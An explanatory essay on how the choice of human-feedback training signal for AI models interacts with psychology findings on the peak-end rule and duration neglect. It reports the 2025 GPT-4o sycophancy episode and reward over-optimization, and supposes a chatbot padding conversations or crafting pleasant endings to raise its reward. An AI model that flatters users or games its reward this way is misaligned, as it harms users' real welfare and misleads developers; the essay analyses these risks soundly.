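# Choosing an AI reward learner's training signal: what predicts people's choices or what tracks their experienced welfare

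## The two criteria and the measurements behind them

Many AI systems, especially chatbots, learn part of their behaviour from human feedback. People rate answers, compare them, react to them or come back for more, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that it gets more of whatever the developer recorded. The human data this procedure uses is the training signal. Choosing a signal is a decision about measurement, and psychologists and economists faced a similar decision well before chatbots existed. They could judge an experience by what people report during it, what they think of it afterwards, or what they choose next, and these measures can disagree.

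A developer might have a log of several thousand conversations, each with a rating for every turn (a message and its reply), a score the user gave at the end of the session, and a note of whether the user came back within the week. She has to pick one of these records to train on. Companies have more measurements to choose from. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks, and favours whether users leave having done what they came for and whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how a team improved a chat model already in public use, adds emoji reactions and requests to regenerate a reply.

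### From signal to behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number that is high for the kind of reply that people judged well. In the last stage, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Many rounds of this change the language model's way of behaving, which researchers call its policy.

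The human data are often comparisons between two replies, which need a formula of their own. A yes-or-no signal is simpler. For most of its user signals, the team behind *CharacterFlywheel* trained a classifier that takes the conversation so far, $x$, and a reply, $y$, and returns a number $u(x,y)$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into a probability between 0 and 1. Write $s=1$ if the signal occurred and $s=0$ if it did not. Training then minimises

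$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\,\big].$$

Suppose the signal did occur. A classifier that had given it a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11; one that had given it 0.1 incurs a loss of about 2.3. Driving the loss down over many examples makes $u$ high for replies that resemble those after which the signal tended to occur. Nothing in the formula depends on what $s$ stands for. The developer can put "gave a closing score above 7" in that slot, or "came back within the week", and the same code will produce a different reward model and, after training, a different policy. (How best to use such signals in reinforcement learning is, according to *CharacterFlywheel*, still an open research question.)

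During this last stage, the policy is trained on the score alone, without access to anyone's experience. If a habit of speech tends to accompany good ratings without making the conversation better, training will strengthen it along with the useful habits, and further optimisation will strengthen it more. Lambert calls this over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps climbing while quality, judged by some outside measure, peaks and then declines. One of his examples is long, confident-sounding replies that are no more helpful. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimization, the policy does improve at what the reward model scores, but that score is the wrong target. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which slows the problem, but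 Lambert thinks nothing removes it while the reward comes from a learned model.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT "noticeably more sycophantic", according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an explanation quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company said it had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. This could have happened even if users clicked carefully and honestly, because they may well have liked the flattering replies.

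### What the records measure

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, supply most of the vocabulary for telling the developer's records apart. They distinguish two meanings of the economist's word "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is to live through, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

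A **momentary rating** is a report, given during an experience, of how good or bad things are at that moment. Kahneman and his co-authors call the underlying quantity instant utility. The developer's turn ratings are momentary ratings if she asks how the conversation is going for the user, but not if she asks the user to grade the accuracy of the last reply.

A **retrospective judgement** is one overall evaluation of an episode, given after it has ended. People make these judgements easily and confidently, but *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) points out that they must first remember the episode and then summarise that memory in a single evaluation, and that both steps are fallible.

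**Total utility** is the sum of the momentary ratings over the length of the episode, which a researcher computes rather than asking people to report. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) justifies summing with the example of a course of painful injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth accepts an additive measure of suffering. Kahneman and colleagues derive summation from a short list of axioms. The sum obeys temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a bad moment makes an episode worse and adding a good one makes it better.

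**Later choice** is what the person goes on to do: which of two episodes she repeats, or whether she opens the product again.

Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that people remember a few moments of an episode and judge it by averaging them. The **peak-end rule** is the finding that retrospective judgements lie close to an average of the most intense moment and the last one. **Duration neglect** is the finding that an episode's length has little independent effect on these judgements. A dull lecture may get more painful as it drags on, but once the later momentary ratings account for that pain, the extra minutes add almost nothing to the verdict. Averaging explains this because the weights sum to one however long the episode lasts, so the moments don't add up to a larger total. An additional bad moment can even improve the verdict if it is milder than the others and comes last, as experiments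 with cold water and with colonoscopies found.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that remembered utility governs what people do next because they have little else to go on. Someone deciding whether to repeat an experience consults her memory of it, so she can learn from her own past to maximise only the utility she remembers. If they are right, a retrospective judgement will usually predict later choice better than the total utility of the experience does, even when the judgement misdescribes the experience.

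### Two rules for picking a signal

The developer can now state what she wants from a signal in two incompatible ways. Under the **choice-predictive criterion** she picks the signal with the highest accuracy in predicting what people later choose. Under the **welfare-tracking criterion** she picks the one with the highest agreement with the record of experience as people lived it. For candidate signals $s$, later choices $C$ and momentary ratings $u_1,\dots,u_T$:

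$$s_{\text{choice}} = \arg\max_s \ \text{accuracy}(s, C), \qquad s_{\text{welfare}} = \arg\max_s \ \text{agreement}\Big(s, \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\Big).$$

The names of the two rules are descriptive and do not imply that either signal is better to train on. "Welfare" here means only how the experience feels.

Asking for momentary ratings interrupts the conversation. A sensible developer would therefore gather them for only a few hundred sessions, record the same users' later choices, and use that sample to test the signals that are easy to collect from everyone. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) already uses something close to the choice-predictive version of this test. It turns a model of user satisfaction into a reward function and validates it by how well it predicts which of two conversations people prefer. These are stated preferences rather than later choices, but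 the logic is the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) observes that researchers typically assume a preference between two stretches of behaviour reflects the summed reward along each, which makes the conflict between preferences and lived experience easy to miss.

There is a good case for following choice, because choices are observable and a developer who defers to them doesn't have to tell users that they are wrong about how they spend their own time. The welfare-tracking criterion needs an extra premise, that how the time feels to the user is what matters in the case at hand. Kahneman and colleagues accept this limit and confine their analysis to situations where a separate value judgement has made experienced utility a relevant standard. Experienced utility may hardly be relevant for someone who wants a tax form filled in, but it is hard to see how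 it could be left out for someone who talks to a chatbot for company most nights.

Neither rule protects the developer from over-optimization, because she measures accuracy or agreement on conversations that the old policy produced. Lambert invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it to control outcomes. The law applies to both of the developer's correlations.

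### A worked example

Suppose users rate each turn from 0 to 10, and two conversations of six turns come out as follows.

| | Turn ratings | Sum | Peak | End | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 36 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Conversation B | 3, 3, 3, 9, 3, 8 | 29 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

A is better when judged by the sum. But a person who judges by peak and end prefers B and gives it the higher closing score. If her choices follow her memory, she would also rather have another conversation like B.

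The effect on training goes beyond one reversed ranking. If the policy raised all four of B's weak turns from 3 to 8, the sum would go from 29 to 49, but the peak-end score would stay at 8.5, because the peak would still be 9 and the last turn still 8. A reward model that reproduced peak-end judgements perfectly would give the policy no extra reward for improving two thirds of the conversation. Yet raising the final turn from 8 to 9 would raise the peak-end score to 9. Training on this signal would therefore direct the policy's effort towards one very good moment and a warm ending.

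Adding ten turns rated 3 to the middle of B does not change its peak-end score, so a policy trained on that score loses no reward for wasting the user's time. But the sum rises from 29 to 59. Because the scale has no negative numbers, every extra turn counts as a gain, however tedious, and a policy trained on the sum would learn to keep people talking.

Most of that fault comes from the choice of zero point. If 5 is the neutral rating, the developer should count each turn by its distance from 5. Conversation A then totals +6 and B totals −1, and the ten tedious turns lower B's total to −21. The choice of zero can change the ranking of two conversations only when their lengths differ, which is why Kahneman and colleagues require a scale on which people can reliably identify the neutral state. Even with the right zero, mildly pleasant padding raises the total. A turn rated 6 adds a point whether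 or not the user had something better to do, because the total leaves out the rest of her day. OpenAI similarly says of its own product that less time spent in it is often a sign that it worked.

### Three meanings of a later signal

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That promise could mean at least three remedies, each requiring different data.

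The developer might ask the user to rate the session once it is over. This rating is a retrospective judgement, so it depends heavily on the session's most intense moments and its ending. The user knows how the conversation went but may not yet know anything about its consequences.

The developer might also wait until the consequences are known and then collect a **hindsight rating**. *RLHS* (2025) models the user as first talking to the AI and then acting on what it told her. Feedback given at the end of the conversation rests on what the paper calls foresight value, the benefit the user expects given her own prediction of what will follow, and the AI may have distorted that prediction. Suppose a traveller asks whether she needs a visa to change planes, and the chatbot warmly assures her that she doesn't. She rates the session 9, but a week later an airline refuses to let her board, and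 she would now rate it 1. Adding up her ratings of each turn would not have caught the error, since every turn was pleasant.

The third possibility is to record whether people return, which measures behaviour and requires no verdict from them. OpenAI takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to", and often it is. But people also come back out of habit or because the last session didn't solve their problem, and someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to return for a month. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure taken in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. Return visits are closer to a measure of wanting.

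Under the choice-predictive criterion, using a hindsight rating is justified only if it predicts later choices better than the closing score does. Under the welfare-tracking criterion, the answer depends on when the record of experience stops. If the traveller's momentary ratings end with the chat, the harm from the bad advice is left out of the total. If they continue through the following week, the total includes the afternoon at the airport, and a hindsight rating may well match it better than any rating she could have given when the session closed.

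## Adding a milder ending to cold-water pain and colonoscopies

The two criteria conflict only when people choose an experience that felt worse at the time than the alternative. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors, reports an experiment designed to produce such choices. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each put one hand in painfully cold water for a short trial and the other hand for a long trial. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the student then kept his hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. At 15 °C the water still hurt, though for most students it hurt distinctly less.

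The students believed the study compared their left and right hands, and nobody told them the trials would differ in any other way. Some had the long trial first, and others had the short one first. During each trial they turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial, and before it was due the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

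Of the 32 students, 22 chose to repeat the long trial, even though it consisted of the whole short trial followed by more pain.

The dial readings fit the peak-end rule. After 60 seconds they averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and they fell by 2.65 points over the last 30 seconds of the long trial. If the reading at 60 seconds was also the peak, the average of peak and end is 8.4 for the short trial and about 7.0 for the long one. The sum of the readings is instead higher for the long trial, because it includes another 30 seconds at roughly 7 points each.

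The rule also predicts that students who felt little or no relief as the water warmed would be indifferent between the trials, because for them both trials ended with pain about as bad as it had been at any point. Of the 11 students in this group, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. The first group is small, but this contrast is better evidence for the rule than the overall majority is, because a general liking for the long trial would have shown up in that group too.

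Using the dial might have drawn participants' attention to the worst and last moments, so the experimenters repeated the study without it. This time 24 of 37 chose the long trial. A majority that large could fairly easily arise by chance (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.1), but the combined result from both groups, 46 of 69, is much harder to explain by chance.

Only 17 of the original 32 students correctly judged that the long trial had lasted longer. Six thought it had been shorter, and nine saw no difference. Even the students who knew which trial was longer hardly used that knowledge when choosing. The correlation between students' choices and their judgements of which trial lasted longer was only 0.16, compared with 0.80 for their judgements of which trial caused more overall discomfort. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."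 Most students wrongly remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable, less cold at its coldest and easier to cope with.

A developer who applied the choice-predictive criterion to these data would clearly pick remembered discomfort. She should discount the 0.80 a little, because the students gave their comparisons after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices. But they evidently did not adjust their judgements of length in this way.

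Kahneman and his co-authors call the preference for the long trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the experimenters doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after the first minute.

### Episodes on paper and on film

The experimenters had reason to expect this result. In 1992, Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given every five minutes by someone doing something unpleasant, such as standing in an awkward position or listening to a loud drill, and asked how bad each episode was overall. People judged 2-5-8-4 to be less bad than 2-5-8, even though it only adds five minutes of discomfort at the end. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of the peak and final ratings from 8 to 6. A reward model fitted to these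 judgments would therefore have to count the added discomfort as an improvement.

When Fredrickson and Kahneman reanalysed these data, the peak and the end, equally weighted, explained 94% of the variance in people's judgements. Adding duration explained another 3%. These figures are unusually high for psychology, and the format probably raised them. A reader can spot the highest and last numbers in a short list at a glance, but has to count the entries to know how long the episode lasted. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) found that people neglect duration in number series like these and that graphs eliminate the neglect.

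Fredrickson and Kahneman tested whether people treat their own experiences the same way. They showed 32 students short, plotless films, six pleasant (such as penguins diving off a glacier) and six unpleasant (such as an amputation). Each film had two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw the long version of some films and the short version of others. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, and after each film they rated their overall pleasure or discomfort by marking a 100-millimetre line.

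The short versions of the pleasant films averaged 37 seconds and the long ones 111. Although the long versions lasted three times as long, their overall marks averaged 53, compared with 50 for the short versions, a difference well within chance. Some of the films became less enjoyable as they went on. Students who saw a puppy playing with a flower for 33 seconds were still mildly pleased at the end, but those who watched for 100 seconds finished slightly on the negative side of the scale and gave the film a lower overall mark.

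In a second study, 96 people ranked the same films. Some knew about the ranking in advance and could keep score as they watched, while others had to rank from memory. The films' length had little effect on the rankings in either group, and even less among those who ranked from memory. The score a user gives at the end of a chatbot session is closer to the immediate ratings in the first study, but a user deciding a week later whether to come back is more like the people who ranked from memory.

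An ending seems to count for more if people regard it as one. In a 1991 experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. Some believed they would not meet again afterward, and their judgment of the whole relationship closely matched how they had felt in the last session. Among those who expected to meet again another day, there was no such match. Many conversations with a chatbot have no clear end, because the user can resume them the next morning, so it would be unwise to assume that the last message affects people's overall judgment as much as the last minute in cold water does.

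### Colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible instrument with a camera through the patient's bowel, often while the patient is awake. Redelmeier and Kahneman studied such patients in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996). The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and afterwards judged the total pain. Their judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain of the last three minutes, but patients with long procedures did not remember them as particularly bad. The doctors and nurses in the room, who had not seen the patients' ratings, also judged the procedure by its worst and last moments and did not consider its length.

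That study did not control how the procedures ended, so a painful ending might have been a sign of a difficult procedure throughout. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) avoids this problem by reporting a randomised trial, with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but much less painful than what had come before. Staff opened sealed envelopes containing the instructions only when the final stage began, so that doctors would not treat the groups differently before then. The patients never learned which group they were in.

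| | Usual ending | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort, as remembered afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked colonoscopy worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

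The milder ending improved how patients remembered the procedure by about a tenth, a solid result that holds after adjusting for age, previous colonoscopies and medication. It is less clear that it increased their total pain. Multiplying average pain by length gives a total of about 99 for the usual ending and 97 for the milder one, so the two groups suffered about equally. The extra time must have added some pain, because the instrument was still inside. But the procedure was extended by less than a minute on average, and at a pain level of 1.7 that adds only one to two points to the total. Small chance differences in the earlier stages were enough to hide an increase of that size. The colonoscopy patients therefore got a better memory with almost no added pain, whereas people in the cold-water experiment came to prefer an experience that was plainly worse.

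The researchers had planned the trial mainly to find out whether patients would come back. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% returned after the milder ending and 48% after the usual one, a difference that is not statistically significant. After adjustment for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and whether it had found anything abnormal, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the milder ending (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%). This result is only just significant, and the researchers used stepwise regression to choose the three adjustments from a longer list, so it should be treated with caution. Among patients whose circumstances made a return unlikely, 43% came back after the milder ending and 32% after the usual one. The ending made no difference among the others. It's plausible that a better memory leads some people to return when they have no strong reason to, but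 this trial alone doesn't establish it.

The trial more firmly supports the idea that memory predicts choice better than experience does. Of the patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. None of the ratings patients gave during the procedure significantly predicted whether they would return. If the developer only wanted to forecast return visits, she would keep the questionnaire and discard the minute-by-minute record.

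Yet the patients' memories followed the peak-end rule less closely than its reputation suggests. Remembered discomfort correlated 0.56 with the average pain of the whole procedure, 0.44 with the worst moment, 0.33 with the last three minutes and 0.32 with the first three. These patients seem to have remembered something like the general level of pain, with the ending contributing to it. Remembered discomfort still correlated only 0.10 with the procedure's length, so it remains a poor guide to total pain.

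Redelmeier and colleagues wanted people to return for the sake of their health, since colonoscopy can save lives by finding bowel cancer. This benefit is the main argument for the milder ending, but it doesn't appear in the pain ratings or in the memory of the pain. It is uncertain how much good the extra visits did, because not everyone needs a second colonoscopy and the researchers did not know what the doctors had advised. The same technique would presumably also bring patients back for a procedure that did them no good. Someone who improves an ending to bring people back therefore needs a separate reason to think that coming back is good for them.

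### Would patients agree to it?

The cold-water experimenters had already noticed that a doctor who applied their finding would face a problem with consent. Suppose she tells a patient beforehand that she will prolong the procedure slightly more than necessary, that this will hurt somewhat, and that the only benefit is that he will remember the procedure as less unpleasant. The experimenters think it safe to assume that few patients would agree. Now suppose the patient has been through both versions and the doctor asks which one he would rather repeat. If he is like the students, he will probably choose the longer one.

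Ordinarily, a preference based on first-hand experience deserves more respect than one based on a description. But here the first-hand preference seems to come from a faulty way of summing up the experience, and the person with only a description has understood the trade correctly. Kahneman and his co-authors doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should prevail.

Their dilemma depends on a guess about what patients would refuse. The colonoscopy trial did not test that guess, because the patients gave written consent to take part in a study but the researchers could not let them know whether they received the longer ending. Some patients might well accept it. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, point out that people also get pleasure and pain from remembering an experience and from anticipating the next one. A patient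 who will dread his next colonoscopy for months could sensibly accept a slightly longer procedure now in return for less dread later. On this view, the procedure's total utility is too narrow a measure, because it leaves out what the patient feels after he leaves the room.

This is a good argument for offering patients the trade, but it doesn't justify the choice most of the students made. They chose the long trial because they disliked the memory of it less, and nothing suggests that they knowingly accepted extra pain in exchange for a better memory. The argument also doesn't justify making the trade for people without asking them. A chatbot trained on closing scores would do that if lengthening a bad conversation to reach a pleasant ending raised its reward.

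### How far the rule holds

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, found a large peak-end effect that held up under all the conditions it examined. The effect was stronger than those of an episode's duration, beginning, least intense moment, trend and variability. The peak-end rule is therefore well supported as a summary of what people's retrospective judgements correlate with.

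A peak-end correlation doesn't show that people consult only those two moments. The peak and the end are part of the average, so a person who judged by the average would also produce that correlation. Studies of well-being in daily life partly support this. According to Scharbert, Back and colleagues (2025), some of these studies find an effect of both peaks and ends, some find only one, and some find neither once they control for the mean of the momentary ratings. In their own data, the effects depended on how they phrased the retrospective question and on whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week.

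Kahneman and his co-authors never claimed the rule was universal. They expected duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people had anticipated, and they suspected that the opening moments sometimes matter most. They also described cases in which the peak has no effect. For example, someone who spends an afternoon hoping for good news and then gets bad news may ignore the hours of hope when judging the afternoon.

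Duration neglect is the more contested half of the theory, and the cold-water choices alone cannot establish it. Ariely and Loewenstein show why with the two series from 1992. Imagine a person who scores an unpleasant episode by adding up all the discomfort and then adding the change over the last step:

$$\text{score} = \text{sum} + \text{final change}$$

$$\text{2-5-8: } 15 + 3 = 18 \qquad\qquad \text{2-5-8-4: } 19 - 4 = 15$$

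This person counts every minute in full and still finds the longer series less bad, because she cares so much about improvement. The students might have been like her. To find out whether length matters, an experimenter has to vary it separately from the ending.

Ariely did so in two earlier experiments. He had spent a long time as a burn patient, and when he surveyed 18 staff at a burn centre, 89% believed that a more painful but shorter treatment leaves a less painful memory. He suspected they were wrong. In the first experiment in *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998), 20 people rated bursts of heat on the forearm. Some bursts were mirror images of each other, delivering the same total heat but with one ending hot and the other cooler. On average, people rated the burst that ended hot as more painful by one standard deviation.

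In the second experiment, 40 people each put a finger in a vice for 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Making the episode four times as long raised the pain rating by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the pressure stayed constant, and by more than half a standard deviation when it varied. Length therefore affects the rating, especially when pain rises and falls, but far less than it would if people added up their pain. The best single predictor of the rating in both response conditions was how quickly the pain was rising or falling in the second half of the episode. These results suggest that shortening a treatment would improve patients' memory of it less than the burn centre's staff supposed, and that the staff should pay more attention to how it ends.

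Ariely and Loewenstein then asked whether the neglect of duration comes from the questions researchers ask. If a colleague asks you to rate your trip to the Grand Canyon, she probably wants to know whether the place is worth visiting. A rating that was higher because you stayed for two weeks would mislead her, so it is more helpful to leave out the length and let her decide how long to stay. The same applies to your own memories. Someone who remembers how bad a dentist's drill is per minute can estimate how bad a long or short appointment will be, which he could not easily do from a memory of the total discomfort.

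To test this, they played people 27 irritating sounds that lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds and varied in loudness. The sounds were the same in all four experiments, but the responses differed. The figures below are standardised regression weights, which show how many standard deviations the response moves when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

| What people did after each sound | Peak | End | Duration |
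|---|---|---|---|
| Rated how annoying it was | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Named the lowest payment they would take to hear it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rated it against a standard sound | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose between hearing it again and hearing the standard | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Duration carried little weight only when people rated the sounds one at a time. When they compared sounds or made a decision with consequences for themselves, duration counted about as much as the ending. The exact weights depend on the range of lengths and loudness in the experiment, and hearing 27 similar sounds in a row probably makes people more alert to length. A closing score for a single conversation is a one-at-a-time rating, so if a developer finds that long-winded sessions get the same scores as short ones, she can't conclude that users don't mind the length.

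The conversational explanation does not account for everything. The colonoscopy patients rated "the total discomfort from the procedure", which sounds like a request for a sum, yet length still hardly mattered. When Ariely and Loewenstein asked 30 of their own participants whether they would have answered differently if the question had said "total" instead of "overall", 28 said no. They reply that people may not know how to report a total of something like pain, just as they would struggle to state the total windiness of a morning. That may be so, but the students in the cold-water study were choosing for themselves between two episodes they had just experienced, and most still picked the longer one. Most likely, people can take length into account, and often do when something draws their attention to it, but an improving end can outweigh it even then.

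Other studies also find one of the theory's two effects without the other. Li and Lapate (2022) showed people varied sequences of emotional material and found a peak-end effect in their later ratings but no duration neglect.

One of Ariely's results complicates the developer's plan to collect turn-by-turn ratings from a few hundred users and compare them with the same users' closing scores. Each person in his vice experiment went through the whole set of pressures twice, but reported the pain continuously only once. When people reported as they went along, their later judgements moved towards the average of their reports and depended less on how long the pain lasted. The average strongly influenced the final judgement only in that condition, and Ariely suspects that the reporting itself caused this. The developer's closing scores would therefore probably agree with the turn ratings more closely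 in her sample than among ordinary users, who never rate a turn. To measure this distortion, she would need a second group that has the same kind of conversations but gives only a closing score.

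## Which record of a holiday predicts wanting to repeat it

In *What to Do on Spring Break*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) asked whether memory also guides choice when people spend a week on something they were looking forward to, rather than minutes in pain in a laboratory or hospital. They followed 41 students through spring-break holidays of four to eleven days, in places such as Florida, Europe and Kentucky. Most travelled with friends, and about three quarters had never visited their destination before.

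The study is useful to the developer because each student supplied nearly every kind of record she might train on. About two weeks before leaving, and again a few days before, the students predicted how strongly they would feel five good emotions, such as joy and calm, and five bad ones, such as irritation and guilt. They also rated how much they agreed with three statements about the trip as a whole, such as "I think this break will be fun". During the trip, a handheld computer beeped at seven random times a day to prompt them to answer the same thirteen questions, reworded in the present tense. They filled in two more questionnaires looking back on the trip, the first a few days after it and the second about four weeks after.

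About five weeks after the trip, when they came in to collect their payment, they also rated whether they would take the same vacation again if they hadn't just been there but knew what they now knew. The scale ran from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes).

Wirtz and his co-authors calculated the momentary record by averaging each student's reports from the day of departure to the day of return. A student who was away for eight days and answered every beep gave 56 reports. Because the record is an average and not a sum, a long trip scores no higher than a short one of the same quality. The study therefore can't show whether total utility would have better predicted students' desire to repeat the trip.

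### Stronger feelings before and after

The students expected to enjoy the holiday more than they reported enjoying it at the time, and they also remembered enjoying it more. Psychologists call this the rosy view. Wirtz and colleagues describe earlier research in which cyclists on a three-week tour of California complained during the trip about rain, dull companions and exhaustion, but afterwards described it much more positively.

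But the students also expected and remembered more bad feeling than they reported during the trip. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people leave out the neutral stretches when they imagine or remember a trip. Someone remembering a week in Florida thinks of the beach and perhaps a quarrel over the bill, but forgets the hours when little happened. The reports on the handheld computer included those hours, which lowered the averages for both good and bad feelings.

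Some of this gap may come from how students interpret the question rather than from faulty memory. A student who rates the whole trip 5 for "joyful" may mean that it had very joyful moments, not that she felt that way at a typical beep.

### What it means that only memory predicted the wish

All three kinds of rating correlated with the wish to repeat the trip, with small correlations for predictions, larger ones for the momentary averages and the largest for the remembered ratings. A developer with only the momentary averages would still have learned something about who wanted to go again.

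The ratings overlap, though, since students who enjoyed the trip at the time generally remembered enjoying it. To separate them, Wirtz and colleagues used path analysis, which fits several linked equations to the same data. Write $P$ for a student's predicted experience, $O$ for the momentary average, $M$ for remembered experience and $W$ for the wish to repeat, each measured in standard deviations from the group's average. The two equations that matter here are

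$$M = aP + bO + \text{error}, \qquad W = cP + dO + eM + \text{error}.$$

If two students made the same predictions and have the same memory of their trips, but one recorded a better time on her handheld computer, a $d$ above zero means she will tend to be keener to go again. Wirtz and colleagues found that $e$, the coefficient on memory, clearly differed from zero, but $c$ and $d$ did not. This held whether they analysed overall enjoyment, good feelings or bad feelings.

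Some invented numbers show how a real correlation can vanish like this. Leave predictions out, and suppose that the momentary average correlates 0.5 with the wish, memory correlates 0.7 with the wish, and the two ratings correlate 0.7 with each other. Then

$$d = \frac{0.5 - 0.7\times 0.7}{1-0.7^2} \approx 0.02, \qquad e = \frac{0.7 - 0.7\times 0.5}{1-0.7^2} \approx 0.69.$$

The momentary average correlates with the wish to return only because it correlates with memory. If these arrows describe causes, the holiday itself still matters, because a better time leads to a better memory, which leads to a stronger wish to return. The result, if it holds, rules out only an effect of the experience that bypasses memory.

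Expectations also seemed to have their own effect on memory (the coefficient $a$ in the first equation). Among students whose reports during the trip were equally good, those who had expected more tended to remember more enjoyment.

### How much 41 students can show

Forty-one people is a small sample for an analysis like this. With the invented correlations above, the 95% confidence interval for $d$ would run from about −0.3 to 0.35. A sample this size can show that memory matters, but it could easily miss a moderate direct effect of the experience.

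Wirtz and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain why the momentary record predicted less well than the remembered ratings. They say the momentary record was by far the more reliable of the two, because it averaged dozens of reports spread over many days. Their argument is sound, since random error would have weakened the remembered ratings' predictions more.

It doesn't deal with timing, however. The students gave the remembered ratings used in the main analysis about a week before they said whether they would go again, whereas the momentary reports were more than a month old. A student who fell out with a travelling companion after coming home would remember the trip less fondly and be less keen to repeat it, but the handheld computer could not have recorded the quarrel. The two late questions are also similar, since students had to judge the whole trip to answer either one. Wirtz and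 colleagues found a similar pattern when they added the ratings from a few days after the trip, but the students were again judging a finished holiday.

Barnes, Mattsson and Sørensen (2016), in *Remembered Experiences and Revisit Intentions*, asked visitors to a Danish safari park how happy and joyful the park had made them, first a day or two after the visit and again six weeks later. The six-week memory better predicted wanting to come back. The researchers attribute this to the way long-term memories form, but visitors were asked about coming back in the same questionnaire as the six-week memory, which could also explain the stronger link. Only 55 of the original 175 visitors completed all three questionnaires, and nobody rated the visit during it.

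Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices*, argue that people's expectations, choices and memories agree with one another, which obscures what they could learn from experience. This suggests another reading of the spring-break result. Suppose a student believes that beach holidays are fun. She may use that belief to predict how her trip will go, fill gaps in her memory of it and decide whether to go again. Her memory would then predict her wish to go again without having caused that wish. The direct link from expectations to memory fits this reading, although the weak link from expectations to the wish counts somewhat against it.

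The study also compared different students, whereas someone making a choice compares options. A cheerful student may remember any trip fondly and want to repeat it, so memory would correlate with the wish to repeat a trip even if it never helped anyone choose between two trips. The cold-water experiment gives stronger evidence on this point because each student had experienced both options.

The gap between memory and experience may depend on who takes part. *What Constitutes a Good Life?* (Wirtz, Chiu and Diener) describes research in which European Americans rated a week more highly overall than the average of their daily reports, while Asian Americans did not. More than half of the students in the spring-break study were Asian. Ratings that users give at the end of a chatbot conversation might likewise be higher than their experience during it in one group and match it fairly well in another.

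### Overall verdicts and remembered scenes

"Memory" could mean a stored verdict ("that was a good film") or the recollection of particular scenes. *Memory underpinnings of future intentions* (Stragà, Del Missier and colleagues, 2017) measured the two separately. In the study, 120 undergraduates read a short description of the Lebanese comedy *Caramel*, said how much they expected to like it, and watched the first 28 minutes. A week later they gave an overall evaluation, recalled as many scenes as they could, and rated each scene for pleasantness. They also said how much they wanted to see the rest of the film or a sequel, what they would pay to see the whole film, and whether they would recommend it.

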